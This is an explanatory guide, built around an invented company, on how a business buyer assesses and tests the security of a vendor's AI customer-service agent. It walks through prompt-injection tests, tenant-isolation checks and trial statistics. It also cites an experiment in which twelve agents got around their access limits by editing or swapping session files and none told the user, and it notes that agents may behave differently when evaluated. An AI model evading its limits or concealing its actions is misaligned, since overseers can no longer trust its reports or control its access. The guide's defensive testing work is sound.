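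## What do standards, certificates and vendor documents tell a buyer?

Before Pellworth signs a contract, its vendor may send a folder of security documents, which can be of five kinds:

- Guidance recommends good practice but doesn't show whether the vendor follows it.
- A risk list names things that can go wrong, so a vendor can check that it has considered each one.
- An audit report gives an outsider's opinion on whether the vendor's controls exist and, in some cases, whether they worked over several months.
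- A test result shows what happened when someone attacked a particular version of the product.
- A contractual promise gives Pellworth a legal claim if the vendor breaks it.

Only the test result is direct evidence of how the agent behaves under attack, and it can go out of date as soon as the vendor changes the model.

### Advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks

The best-known guidance is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published on 1 May 2026. The partners were CISA and the National Security Agency in the United States, and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They group the risks of agents into five categories:

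- Privilege: an agent has more access than it needs, or an impostor uses its identity.
- Design and configuration: an organisation sets the agent up badly, for example by checking permissions only at start-up.
- Behaviour: the agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an attacker manipulates it.
- Structure: a failure spreads through connected agents and tools.
- Accountability: nobody can establish what caused an action or who was responsible for it.

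Taken literally, the agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks would rule out Pellworth's agent, which reads customer records and issues refunds, and much of what vendors sell. Salesforce's Agentforce works with CRM data, and Anthropic has promoted support agents that issue refunds. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a marketing page from a company that sells a customer-service agent, lists data leakage, prompt injection and unsafe tool calls among the common risks of such agents. It presents certification as a way for buyers to assess these risks and does not treat them as a reason to avoid the product.

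The agencies' recommendations allow for riskier uses. They call for human approval of high-stakes actions and fresh credentials before privileged ones, which would hardly be necessary if agents did only low-risk work. The agencies also recommend starting with low-risk tasks and adding access in phases. The limit to low-risk tasks therefore makes most sense as a starting point while standards and tests are immature. CISA's announcement (2026) omits this limit from its summary of the main recommendations, so someone who read only the announcement would get a milder message.

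NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) warns that security problems could hold back adoption that would otherwise make the US economy more competitive. At Pellworth, wider use of agents would give customers faster answers and staff less routine work.

The agencies advise putting reversibility ahead of efficiency, and Pellworth's two main risks differ in how reversible they are. A false refund of £180 to the original card is a small loss that Pellworth may be able to recover, but nobody can recall a leaked customer list. Pellworth therefore has more reason to worry about the agent's access to records than about small refunds within firm limits.

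### What NIST has and hasn't finished

A vendor that calls its agent "NIST compliant" should say which publication it means. As of early December 2026, NIST had several projects on agents but had not published a set of security controls for agents.

NIST's request for information came out on 8 January 2026, with comments due by 9 March. NIST asked what documents model makers should give to companies that build agents on their models, and how good current user documentation is. It also asked which disclosures could create new vulnerabilities. Because of that risk, a vendor may reasonably insist on confidentiality before sharing detailed results of attacks on its product.

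*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a notice for a talk on 10 November, reports over 600 formal responses but still describes the demonstration as planned. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, so it wouldn't help Pellworth decide whether to trust a restaurant's purchasing agent that places orders in its web shop.

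NIST's August blog post on the responses, *Back to the Future*, warns that people commonly give agents their own passwords, or long-lived keys that give too much access. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, with narrow credentials that expire quickly. It also names Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, a standard that ties a token to a secret key, so that a thief needs both. That could have made the tokens stolen from Drift harder to use, unless the thieves had taken the secret keys too. Buyers can ask vendors about these measures now, because the standards already exist.

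NIST's other main project is a set of overlays for SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls for information systems. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to a particular use. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists planned overlays for single agents and for systems of several agents. But in early December the only draft available was a January outline for predictive AI, meaning AI used for tasks such as forecasting.

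Until 20 October, the project was called "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems". NIST renamed it because an executive order of 29 September directed US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The project still covers ordinary chat assistants, so the new name doesn't mean a move to more advanced technology. Searches for newer documents should include both terms.

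The newest relevant publication is a NIST (2026) draft, released on 9 November with comments due by 18 December. It classifies attacks on AI systems, especially agents, and the measures against them. It should help buyers and vendors use the same words for the same attacks, but an auditor couldn't certify a product against it.

NIST's publications can matter to buyers even when no law requires anyone to follow them. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) points out that they often influence procurement standards and regulators' expectations. Pellworth could therefore ask its vendor to review the agent against the overlays once NIST publishes them.

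### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP is a non-profit known for its lists of common software security risks. It published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, according to *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* by the security company Cycode.

| OWASP's entry | What it could look like at Pellworth |
|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | A customer's email makes the agent collect other customers' invoices |
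| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent sends those invoices out with its ordinary email tool |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | A junior salesperson uses the agent to get records she may not open herself |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An attacker takes over the address checker that Pellworth connected |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent runs a program that an attacker supplied |
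| 6. Memory and context poisoning | A false refund rule stays in the agent's stored notes and affects later cases |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | A forged message tells an accounts agent that a clerk has approved a payment |
| 8. Cascading failures | One agent misreads a price, and other agents issue refunds based on it |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | A clerk approves a bad refund because the agent explains it convincingly |
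| 10. Rogue agents | An agent pursues a goal that Pellworth never gave it |

One attack can involve several entries in the OWASP Top 10. *OWASP just released its first Top 10 for Agentic AI*, by the security vendor Straiker, describes a hijacked goal that leads to tool misuse and then to cascading failures that people miss because they trust the agent's confident output. A product that blocks only one of these steps may still be useful, but its vendor shouldn't claim that it covers the whole list.

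None of the ten headings is about tenant isolation. A weakness under one of them could expose another tenant's data, but isolation can also fail because of an ordinary software bug, as it did at Asana. Pellworth's vendor could discuss all ten risks thoroughly and still say little about how it stops other customers from seeing Pellworth's data.

A vendor that claims to "cover the OWASP Top 10" may have built a strong control for each of the ten risks or may only have discussed them. The claim becomes useful when the vendor names the control for each entry and shows how someone tested it.

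### What auditors examine

Buyers of business software most often see a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a vendor's controls against criteria set by the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but the vendor chooses whether to include confidentiality, privacy and two other categories.

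ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to identify its information security risks, choose controls and keep reviewing both, and an auditor checks that it does. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to managing AI, including who is responsible for an AI system and how the organisation assesses the system's effects. Both certificates are evidence of an orderly organisation, but they don't measure how often a prompt injection succeeds.

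The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a certification specifically for AI agents, in 2025. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in areas such as security, reliability and privacy. Audits are annual, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter.

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Must someone test for prompt injection? | Must someone test for leaks between tenants? |
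|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The vendor's controls for its service | No | No, though the auditor may examine controls on access |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How the organisation manages information security | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the organisation manages AI | No | No |
| AIUC-1 | Controls for a particular agent, and the agent's behaviour in tests | Yes, every quarter | It requires safeguards, but the evidence may be code or settings |

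A vendor can do more than a scheme requires, such as commissioning an attack test and showing the results to its SOC 2 auditor. Pellworth has to read the SOC 2 report to learn whether it did, because a logo on the vendor's website doesn't show what the auditor examined.

AIUC-1's *Security* describes a quarterly requirement for red-teaming against prompt injection, in which testers attack the agent with its owner's permission. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* adds that outside experts must check at least every three months whether tool calls can take unauthorised actions or reach restricted information. These requirements address the main problems of agents more directly than the older schemes do.

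The evidence for tenant isolation is weaker. According to LatticeFlow, AIUC-1 requires safeguards against exposing one customer's data to another. The compliance site myctrl.tools lists a screenshot of a permission check in the code as one form of evidence. The screenshot proves only that the check exists in one place, so Pellworth should ask whether anyone has tried to read one tenant's data from another tenant's account.

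Another scheme, from the certification organisation HITRUST, requires security testing of AI systems. In its draft wording, the organisation itself carries out reviews, tests or audits to confirm that the testing took place. A buyer would still need to know which attacks the testers tried and how many succeeded.

### How much weight does an AIUC-1 certificate deserve?

Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to companies that pass. The vendor also chooses and pays its auditor. Zack Korman, who found the gap in Copilot's audit log, argues that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when ratings were inflated partly because the rated companies paid for them.

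AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes a loss. This is a fair answer for losses that lead to an insurance claim, but less convincing for data theft that nobody notices, which PipeLeak could have caused.

A certificate's scope may cause more trouble than bias. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product to certify and with which tools. Pellworth's vendor could get a certificate for an agent that answers questions about deliveries, then sell Pellworth a version that also pays refunds. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. They should also ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

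Buyers also shouldn't assume that a company's agents hold a certificate just because the company belongs to the consortium behind the scheme. Resilient Cyber's *AIUC-1*, written by a member of the AIUC-1 consortium, names Salesforce, HubSpot and Oracle among the other members.

The joint guidance warns that current methods of evaluating agents can miss critical problems, which makes reliable validation of their security "nearly impossible". If this is right, passing a test shows little more than that the agent resisted those attacks under those conditions. That is still better evidence than a policy document, so between two otherwise similar vendors, Pellworth should prefer the one that can show recent attack tests on the exact product it sells.

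### Who is responsible for a wrong refund?

Suppose an attacker's email makes Pellworth's original agent refund £250 that nobody was owed. At least four parties influenced the result:

- The model maker trained the model that followed the attacker's text.
- The vendor wrote the agent's instructions, built the checks around the model and stored the credentials.
- The payment service, which supplied the refund tool, decided what the tool accepts and how narrow its credentials can be.
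- Pellworth connected the payment service, chose the £250 limit and decided not to have a clerk approve small refunds.

Each party can point to something that another could have done. The joint guidance doesn't settle who is responsible. Its advice on design is mainly for developers, but its advice on deployment and operation is for both vendors and the organisations that use the agent. The agencies say that both groups should monitor the agent, for example, but not what each should watch for. Pellworth and the vendor could each assume that the other is looking for unusual refunds. The agencies therefore advise organisations to set out who is accountable and who owns each risk.

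The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, divides responsibilities by role in its AI Controls Matrix. The *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) make customers responsible for controls on AI risks within their own organisations. For companies that build AI applications, the *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tell auditors to look for records of attack tests by independent specialists. For model makers, the *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* call for independent assessments every year but for adversarial testing only "where applicable". A buyer can't tell from this wording whether anyone has done such testing on a given model.

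Large platforms leave much of the security work to their customers. AWS tells customers in its documentation to make sure that models and applications retrieve only data the user is allowed to see. Salesforce and ServiceNow expected customers to change the default settings that made the PipeLeak and Now Assist attacks possible.

This division is reasonable for a setting that customers know about and can change. Pellworth can decide whether a clerk approves refunds, so it should bear some responsibility for that choice. It can't see or change the code that separates its records from another tenant's, so a general clause that makes customers "responsible for configuration" shouldn't cover a failure of tenant isolation.

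Documentation and public statements show where a vendor thinks its responsibility ends, but the vendor can usually revise them whenever it likes. Pellworth needs the important points in the contract:

- The vendor is responsible for tenant isolation and for the credentials it stores.
- The vendor tells Pellworth about a suspected leak within a fixed number of hours. Asana and Salesloft both left customers unaware of the real problem at first.
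- The vendor gives notice before it changes the model, the tools or any default that affects security.
- The same duties apply to the companies the vendor relies on, including the model maker.
- The vendor doesn't train shared models on Pellworth's records without permission.

The value of a vendor's promise depends on how much Pellworth can recover if the vendor breaks it. If Pellworth pays £12,000 a year and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, Pellworth can recover at most £12,000, which may not cover the cost of investigating a leak and notifying thousands of customers. A small customer may be unable to negotiate a higher cap, but it can reduce its possible loss by connecting fewer systems to the agent.

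### Documents that answer the remaining questions

Many buyers send vendors a security questionnaire, but the answers can be hard to interpret. Wolfia's *What measures prevent AI from leaking data between customers?* offers vendors a ready-made reply that their own teams can adapt. The reply includes sound measures, such as checking permissions on every request and never sharing caches between tenants. But a vendor could send Pellworth this reply whether or not it had taken any of those measures.

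Pellworth should therefore ask for documents specific enough for an engineer to test, such as a list of every shared data store and the rule that protects each one. A general claim like "We isolate all customer data" is hard to check.

| Question that a certificate may leave open | Document to request | Details to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Did the audit cover this product? | The full audit report | The agent, tools, model versions and dates, along with any failures the auditor found |
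| How well does the agent resist attack? | The latest independent attack test | The number of attempts, the success rate and whether the testers adapted their attacks |
| What could a thief do with a stolen credential? | A list of credentials and permissions | The records each one opens, its expiry time and whether it works without a secret key |
| What keeps tenants apart? | The isolation design and results of tests with two tenants | Search, memory, caches, credentials and logs as well as the database |
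| Which software does the product contain? | A software bill of materials, which lists its components | The versions of MCP kits and other shared code |
| Who else handles the data? | A list of the vendor's suppliers and models | Any model that answers when the usual one doesn't |
| Which protections are on? | A list of default settings | Approval for emails and refunds, and whether new defaults apply to existing customers |
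| Could Pellworth investigate an incident? | A complete log of one sample case | The source of each text, the rule applied and the person who approved the action |

The agencies recommend consulting guidance on software bills of materials, which list a product's components, when buying agents. Such a list would show Pellworth whether a product contains one of the faulty MCP kits.

SOC 2 reports contain two further parts that buyers often skip. One lists the controls that the vendor expects its customers to run, such as removing the accounts of employees who leave. The other names suppliers whose controls the auditor may not have examined. If one of these suppliers runs the model, it receives everything the agent reads, so Pellworth needs a separate report from it.

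A small vendor may not have all eight documents. Pellworth should insist first on the list of credentials and the results of tests with two tenants, because its own refund limits and approvals offer little protection if the vendor's credential controls or tenant separation fail. If the vendor can't supply them, Pellworth could begin with an agent that drafts replies to general questions about ovens and has no access to invoices or customer records.

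## How can a buyer test a vendor's controls?

Pellworth can learn from documents which controls its vendor claims to have, but it has to test the controls to find out whether they work. It doesn't need to invent attacks to do this. The plan below comes mostly from OWASP AI Exchange's public guide, *AI security testing*, and mainly checks what ordinary software does when a request breaks a rule.

Suppose the vendor offers Pellworth a trial of an improved agent. A single model still reads messages and calls tools, but software now limits each case to one customer's account, a clerk approves every refund, and replies go only to the address on the account. Pellworth's staff can also ask the agent questions.

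### Permission and a realistic trial

Pellworth needs the vendor's written permission to run tests, because tests on a shared service could affect other customers. The GenAI Red Teaming Manual from OWASP describes an eight-phase method. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, testers begin by agreeing on objectives and rules of engagement. Pellworth's rules should name the test accounts, the dates, the maximum number of requests and a contact at the vendor. If a real customer's data appears, the tester should stop, open nothing further and report it.

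The vendor sets up two test tenants with fake customers, invoices and staff accounts. The payment service runs in a test mode that moves no money, and Pellworth owns every outside mailbox and web address used in the test. OWASP AI Exchange advises testing with the same model version, instructions, tools, permissions and settings as the live product. Otherwise, Pellworth may test a safer product than the one it gets.

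The fake data should look real. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, and a customer called "Test Victim" could reveal to an agent that it is being tested.

Pellworth should run about twenty ordinary refund cases before trying to get past the controls. If the agent can't find any invoices, its failure to find a restricted one doesn't show that the controls work. These cases also show how often the controls block honest customers. Staff who have never tested an agent can practise on FinBot, an application that OWASP (2025) offers for this purpose.

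### Eight checks

| Check | Setup | Expected result | What failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and rights | List every tool and everything its credential permits, next to what a refund case needs | The two lists match | Anyone who deceives the model or steals the credential gains the extra rights |
| Restricted data | A fake junior salesperson asks the agent for an invoice she may not open; an engineer then sends the same request straight to the invoice tool | The tool refuses every request that reaches it | Staff can get around their own access limits by asking the agent |
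| Planted instructions | In each field that outsiders can write to, plant a harmless instruction to look up another fake customer's invoice | The model doesn't try, and the software would refuse if it did | If the model tries, outsiders can influence it; if the lookup succeeds, they can also reach data |
| Outbound channels | Try to send a fake record to a mailbox that isn't on the account; show staff a reply containing an image from Pellworth's own web server | The mailbox stays empty and the web server receives no request | A deceived model could send data out this way |
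| Approval and spending limits | Send the refund tool requests that lack approval or exceed a limit; change a refund after a clerk approves it | The payment software refuses them all | The limit depends on the model, or the approval covers more than the clerk saw |
| Two tenants | Plant marked test records in one tenant and search for them from the other, with and without the model | Each tenant finds only its own records | Tenant isolation has failed |
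| Revoked access | Withdraw a permission and delete a document while the agent is working, then repeat the earlier requests | The software refuses at once, and searches no longer find the document | Former employees and thieves can keep using old access |
| Logs | Keep a timed list of everything the testers do and compare it with the vendor's log | The log has every event, with the right account and cause | Pellworth couldn't reconstruct a real incident |

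OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* has separate tests for several of these subjects, including indirect prompt injection, the limits of an agent's behaviour and data theft while a system is running. Pellworth can ask the vendor's engineers whether they have run these tests.

Before planting the instructions, Pellworth has to list every field that outsiders can write to, such as emails, attachments, order comments and web forms, along with the CRM notes. The tester must enter each instruction by the normal route and should confirm that it reached the model. If the agent never read a note, its good behaviour doesn't show how it handles hostile notes. OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing long conversations separately, because an agent that resists a single message may comply after several.

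In the approval check, Pellworth should find out what determines whether a refund goes to a clerk. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say the system's designers or operators should decide this, not the agent. If the model controls which refunds need approval, input that deceives it can make every refund skip approval.

### Refusals by the model and by the system

Suppose a junior salesperson asks for a colleague's invoice and the agent replies that it can't share it. The invoice tool may have blocked the request, or the model may have generated that reply without calling the tool. The reply looks the same either way, so the tester needs the tool's log to tell which happened.

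| What the model did | What the system did | What Pellworth has learned |
|---|---|---|
| Made no call | Had nothing to refuse | The model declined this time, and the system's control is untested |
| Requested the invoice | Refused | The control worked, although the model didn't decline |
| Requested the invoice | Returned it | The control failed, even if the agent's answer leaves the invoice out |

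Whether the model refuses an employee's request for an invoice she isn't allowed to see depends on the wording of the request, the model's version and some chance. Software that compares her rights with the owner of the invoice should give the same result however she words the request. An engineer therefore also sends the request straight to the tool. If the tool returns the invoice, the control has failed, even if the model has refused every request so far.

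OWASP AI Exchange counts a document search as failed if it returns text the user isn't allowed to see, even if the model then declines to use it. By then, the text has already left the protected store.

Baig and colleagues, who ran the hotel experiment on tenant isolation, report that they first mistakenly counted trials in which the tool could not return another hotel's data as evidence that the models resisted injections. This made some models look safer than they were. They corrected the mistake by measuring the models' resistance only in trials where the attack could have succeeded if the model had obeyed it.

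Automated attack tools can make it easier to mistake a test of the model for a test of the system around it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) calls PyRIT, a Microsoft toolkit that automates attacks on AI systems, a "force multiplier" for testers but not a full replacement for testing the whole agent system. A vendor that shows Pellworth only a PyRIT report may have tested how the model responds but not what the payment software would allow. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, from the Singapore government agency IMDA, also treats testing an application's output and testing its components as separate topics.

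### Taking verdicts from records

Pellworth should judge whether a check passed by looking at the system where the effect would occur, never by the agent's answer. In the hotel experiment, twelve agents got around their limits and none told the user. The payment service shows whether a refund went through, the test mailbox shows whether an email arrived, and the invoice tool's record shows what the tool returned.

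Server records can also mislead. Baig and colleagues first looked for agents that had switched to a new session file, and found five of the twelve. The other seven had edited the file they were given, and the researchers found them only by checking which hotel was in force for each call. Other agents borrowed a session file from a neighbouring trial, so the log attributed their actions to that trial. As a result, one well-behaved agent appeared to have obeyed an injection.

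Pellworth can reduce such errors by giving each trial its own account and noting when the trial starts and ends. If the vendor's log doesn't match the payment service's data on a refund, the tester should find out why before recording a verdict.

A test can also be unable to fail. One of Baig and colleagues' checks at first recorded the same verdict whatever the database returned. Pellworth can guard against this by including some requests that should succeed, such as an employee's request for their own invoices. If the results don't show those invoices as "returned", the test is broken.

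### Marked test records

A marked test record is a fake record with a unique value, so finding that value elsewhere proves a leak. For example, a buyer could add a fake restaurant to one tenant, with an invented surname and an invoice number that occur nowhere else. If that number appears in the other tenant, the match can't be a coincidence.

Pellworth should use a different value in each place where data could leak, such as an invoice, a CRM note, an uploaded document and an earlier conversation. If a value leaks, it shows which store to investigate. Each value should be in a field that software copies exactly, because a model may paraphrase a sentence.

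The tester searching from the other tenant must not type the marked value into a question, because the agent might repeat it in its answer and the test would then report a false leak. The tester can instead ask about a subject that both tenants' documents cover, such as refunds for faulty ovens, so the search could plausibly return the wrong tenant's document. The tester should also ask permitted questions, as Arceo and Narsing did in their experiment, to confirm that the search works.

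The tester then looks for marked values in both the search results and the answers. The two tenants should also send requests at the same time and in alternating order, because a fault in a shared cache may appear only when one customer's request follows another's.

### How many trials are enough?

Tests of ordinary software need only a few trials for each rule, because one refund above the limit proves that the limit doesn't work. A model may behave differently each time, so OWASP AI Exchange recommends reporting a rate instead of a single pass or fail.

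Suppose the model obeys planted instructions at an unknown rate p, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Pellworth wants enough trials that a model with a 5% failure rate would pass them all no more than one time in twenty:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

If 59 trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, Pellworth needs 299 trials without a failure (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, rounded up).

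| Trials, all without a failure | The failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For a rough estimate, divide three by the number of trials. (Baig and colleagues' limit of 10% for 33 clean trials comes from a more cautious formula. The one used here gives 8.7%.)

If the model fails once in 59 trials, its true failure rate could be almost 8%. Pellworth can't discard that failure and start counting again. If it had planned to tolerate one failure, it would have needed 93 trials to show that the rate is below 5%.

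The trials also have to be independent. Sending the same email 59 times measures only how the agent responds to that email. Pellworth would learn more from sending six different emails ten times each, but still less than from sending 60 different ones. If all six came from the same published collection, they may also share a style that the model learned to resist in training.

### Why a clean result doesn't bound an attacker

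The 5% limit applies only to instructions like the ones Pellworth planted, and an adaptive attacker can try others. In Anthropic's coding tests, a stronger automated attacker succeeded far more often than a weaker one against the same model. More trials of the weaker attack would not have revealed this.

Baig and colleagues write that passing n trials "bounds a rate and not a possibility". Pellworth should therefore use the planted instructions to find fields that are especially easy to exploit. For assurance against a determined attacker, it should rely on the checks in which it assumes the model is already deceived, such as the requests sent straight to the refund tool.

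### Pellworth's results

Pellworth and one of the vendor's engineers spend four days on the tests. The results below are invented, like the company.

| Check | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and rights | The agent has the expected tools and one more, which exports the whole customer list | Fail |
| Restricted data | Of 20 questions, the model declined 18 and called the invoice tool for two; the tool returned both invoices, and also returned one to the engineer | Fail |
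| Planted instructions | No attempts in 60 trials each for emails, web forms and order comments; three attempts in 60 for CRM notes, all refused by the software | Model weak on CRM notes; system passed |
| Outbound channels | No email reached the unapproved mailbox, but staff browsers loaded the image from Pellworth's web server | Fail |
| Approval and spending limits | The payment software refused all 15 improper requests, including five that changed after approval | Pass |
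| Two tenants | No marked record crossed in 300 questions through the agent or 40 direct searches; each tenant found its own records | Pass for the stores tested |
| Revoked access | The agent could still look up invoices for 25 minutes after Pellworth withdrew its permission in the vendor's settings | Fail |
| Logs | The vendor's log had 25 of 40 planted events; the 15 missing ones were the requests sent straight to the refund tool | Fail |

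The records from the restricted-data check show that the invoice tool never verified the employee's rights, so any employee who kept asking would eventually get a restricted invoice. Someone who read only the agent's answers would have thought the check went fairly well, because the agent disclosed one invoice in 20 conversations and its other answers sounded properly cautious.

The software refused every lookup outside the customer's account, so the three attempts in 60 trials with CRM notes exposed nothing. That makes the result less worrying than it looks, even though the true attempt rate for such instructions could be about 12% and would be higher with a better attacker. A hostile note could still make a reply misleading, but the reply would go only to the account holder.

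The missing log entries matter, however few they are, because the vendor's log records only requests that come through the agent. A thief with a stolen credential could call the refund tool directly and leave no entry in that log. Pellworth found the 15 requests because the payment service had recorded them.

On these results, Pellworth could reasonably buy the agent for customer refund cases and leave the staff feature switched off. Its decision has five conditions:

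- The vendor removes the export tool and stops staff browsers from loading outside images. Pellworth repeats both checks before the agent handles real data.
- Staff can't ask the agent questions until the invoice tool checks each employee's rights.
- In an emergency, Pellworth cancels the agent's credentials in the accounting and payment systems themselves. It tests that this takes effect at once, because the vendor's own setting took 25 minutes.
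- The vendor agrees in the contract to log direct requests by a fixed date. Until then, Pellworth keeps the payment service's records and compares them with approved cases every night.
- A clerk continues to approve every refund.

This follows the joint guidance's advice to add access in phases. Pellworth can accept the remaining faults because it can switch off the affected feature or limit the damage itself. However, no setting on Pellworth's side could have contained a leak between tenants. If one marked record had leaked between tenants, Pellworth should have refused to connect any real data until the vendor found the cause and an outsider confirmed the repair.

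Another buyer might decide differently with the same results. OWASP AI Exchange says that a test fails if the harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is, and that a low observed rate alone doesn't justify dismissing a severe outcome. A clinic whose invoices reveal patients' treatments might reject the agent over the 25-minute delay alone.

### When to test again

The results apply to the version Pellworth tested. OWASP's *Agent Security Regression Harness*, a project for repeating security tests automatically, warns that small changes to an agent can silently bring back old failures. Its examples include changes to instructions, model settings, tool permissions and approval steps.

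A change of model matters especially because models differed so widely in the hotel experiment. A vendor that switches models to save money or increase speed could unintentionally make its product much safer or much less safe.

Pellworth doesn't have to repeat the whole plan after every change.

| What changed | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|
| The main model or a backup model | Ordinary cases, planted instructions, and restricted-data questions put to the agent |
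| The agent's instructions | The same checks, along with approvals |
| A tool or its permissions | Tools and rights, requests sent straight to the tool, outbound channels and logs |
| Logins, storage, search or caches | Two tenants, restricted data and revoked access |

Any test that finds a fault should stay in the set permanently. NeuralTrust reports that the OWASP manual recommends this for successful attacks, so that developers notice if a repaired weakness returns. Pellworth should also run a short set of tests on a fixed schedule, such as once a quarter, in case the vendor changes something without notice.

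### What Pellworth can't see from outside

Even a thorough trial covers only the features and data stores that Pellworth can reach. It can't show the vendor's code or who can open the credential store. OWASP AI Exchange recommends reporting untested areas as findings, and Pellworth should request specific evidence for each.

| What Pellworth can't observe | Evidence to request |
|---|---|
| Whether every tool applies the tenant filter | A code scan that traces each tool's route to the database |
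| Whether search and its caches separate tenants | Tests sent directly to the search index with different tenants' credentials, including searches for deleted documents |
| Whether the trial matches the live product | Dated lists of models, tools and settings from both |
| Who could read or steal the stored credentials | Access records for the credential store, and a conventional security test of the systems around it |
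| Whether an agent could alter or suppress its own logs | The result of a test in which an agent under attack tried to |
| How the agent holds up against adaptive attacks | A recent report from independent testers |

A buyer can reasonably ask for the code scan. Baig and colleagues ran one on their hotel system and found no tool that reached the database by another path. They also published a list of what they had not tested. A vendor's report that includes such a list deserves more trust than one presented as complete.

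Pellworth can judge an independent report using OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*, which warns about superficial "jailbreak-only" testing, in which testers only try to make a model produce forbidden text. Pellworth would learn almost nothing about false refunds or leaks between tenants from a report on such testing. Pellworth should also ask how many of the testers' actions the vendor failed to notice, a measure that appears in *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, a summary of the Cloud Security Alliance's testing guide.

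### What a small company can do in one day

A company without security staff can run a shorter version of the test in a day if the vendor has already given permission and prepared two test tenants. A vendor engineer needs to be available for the requests that bypass the model.

| Time | Work |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | Compare the agent's tools and rights with what the job needs |
| 10:00 | Run ten ordinary cases, then ask for restricted records from a junior account |
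| 11:00 | Plant one harmless instruction in each field outsiders can write to, and run each five times |
| 13:00 | Test outbound channels, and send improper refund requests straight to the tool |
| 14:30 | Plant marked records in both tenants and ask 20 questions from each side |
| 15:30 | Withdraw a permission during a conversation and time how long it keeps working |
| 16:00 | Compare the day's events with the vendor's log |

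A buyer can find a missing control in a day of testing, but a day is too short to show that a model's failure rate is low. After twenty trials without a failure, the true rate could still be almost 14% at 95% confidence, and after five it could be about 45%. Sending requests directly to the tools is more informative for the time it takes, because a refund tool that accepts even one unapproved request has clearly failed.

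If there isn't time for every test that day, the company should drop the planted-instruction tests first. Published tests show that some injections succeed against every model, so a few more trials would add little. The company can't learn without the other tests whether the vendor's refund tool enforces the limit, or whether the other test tenant can see the company's invoices.
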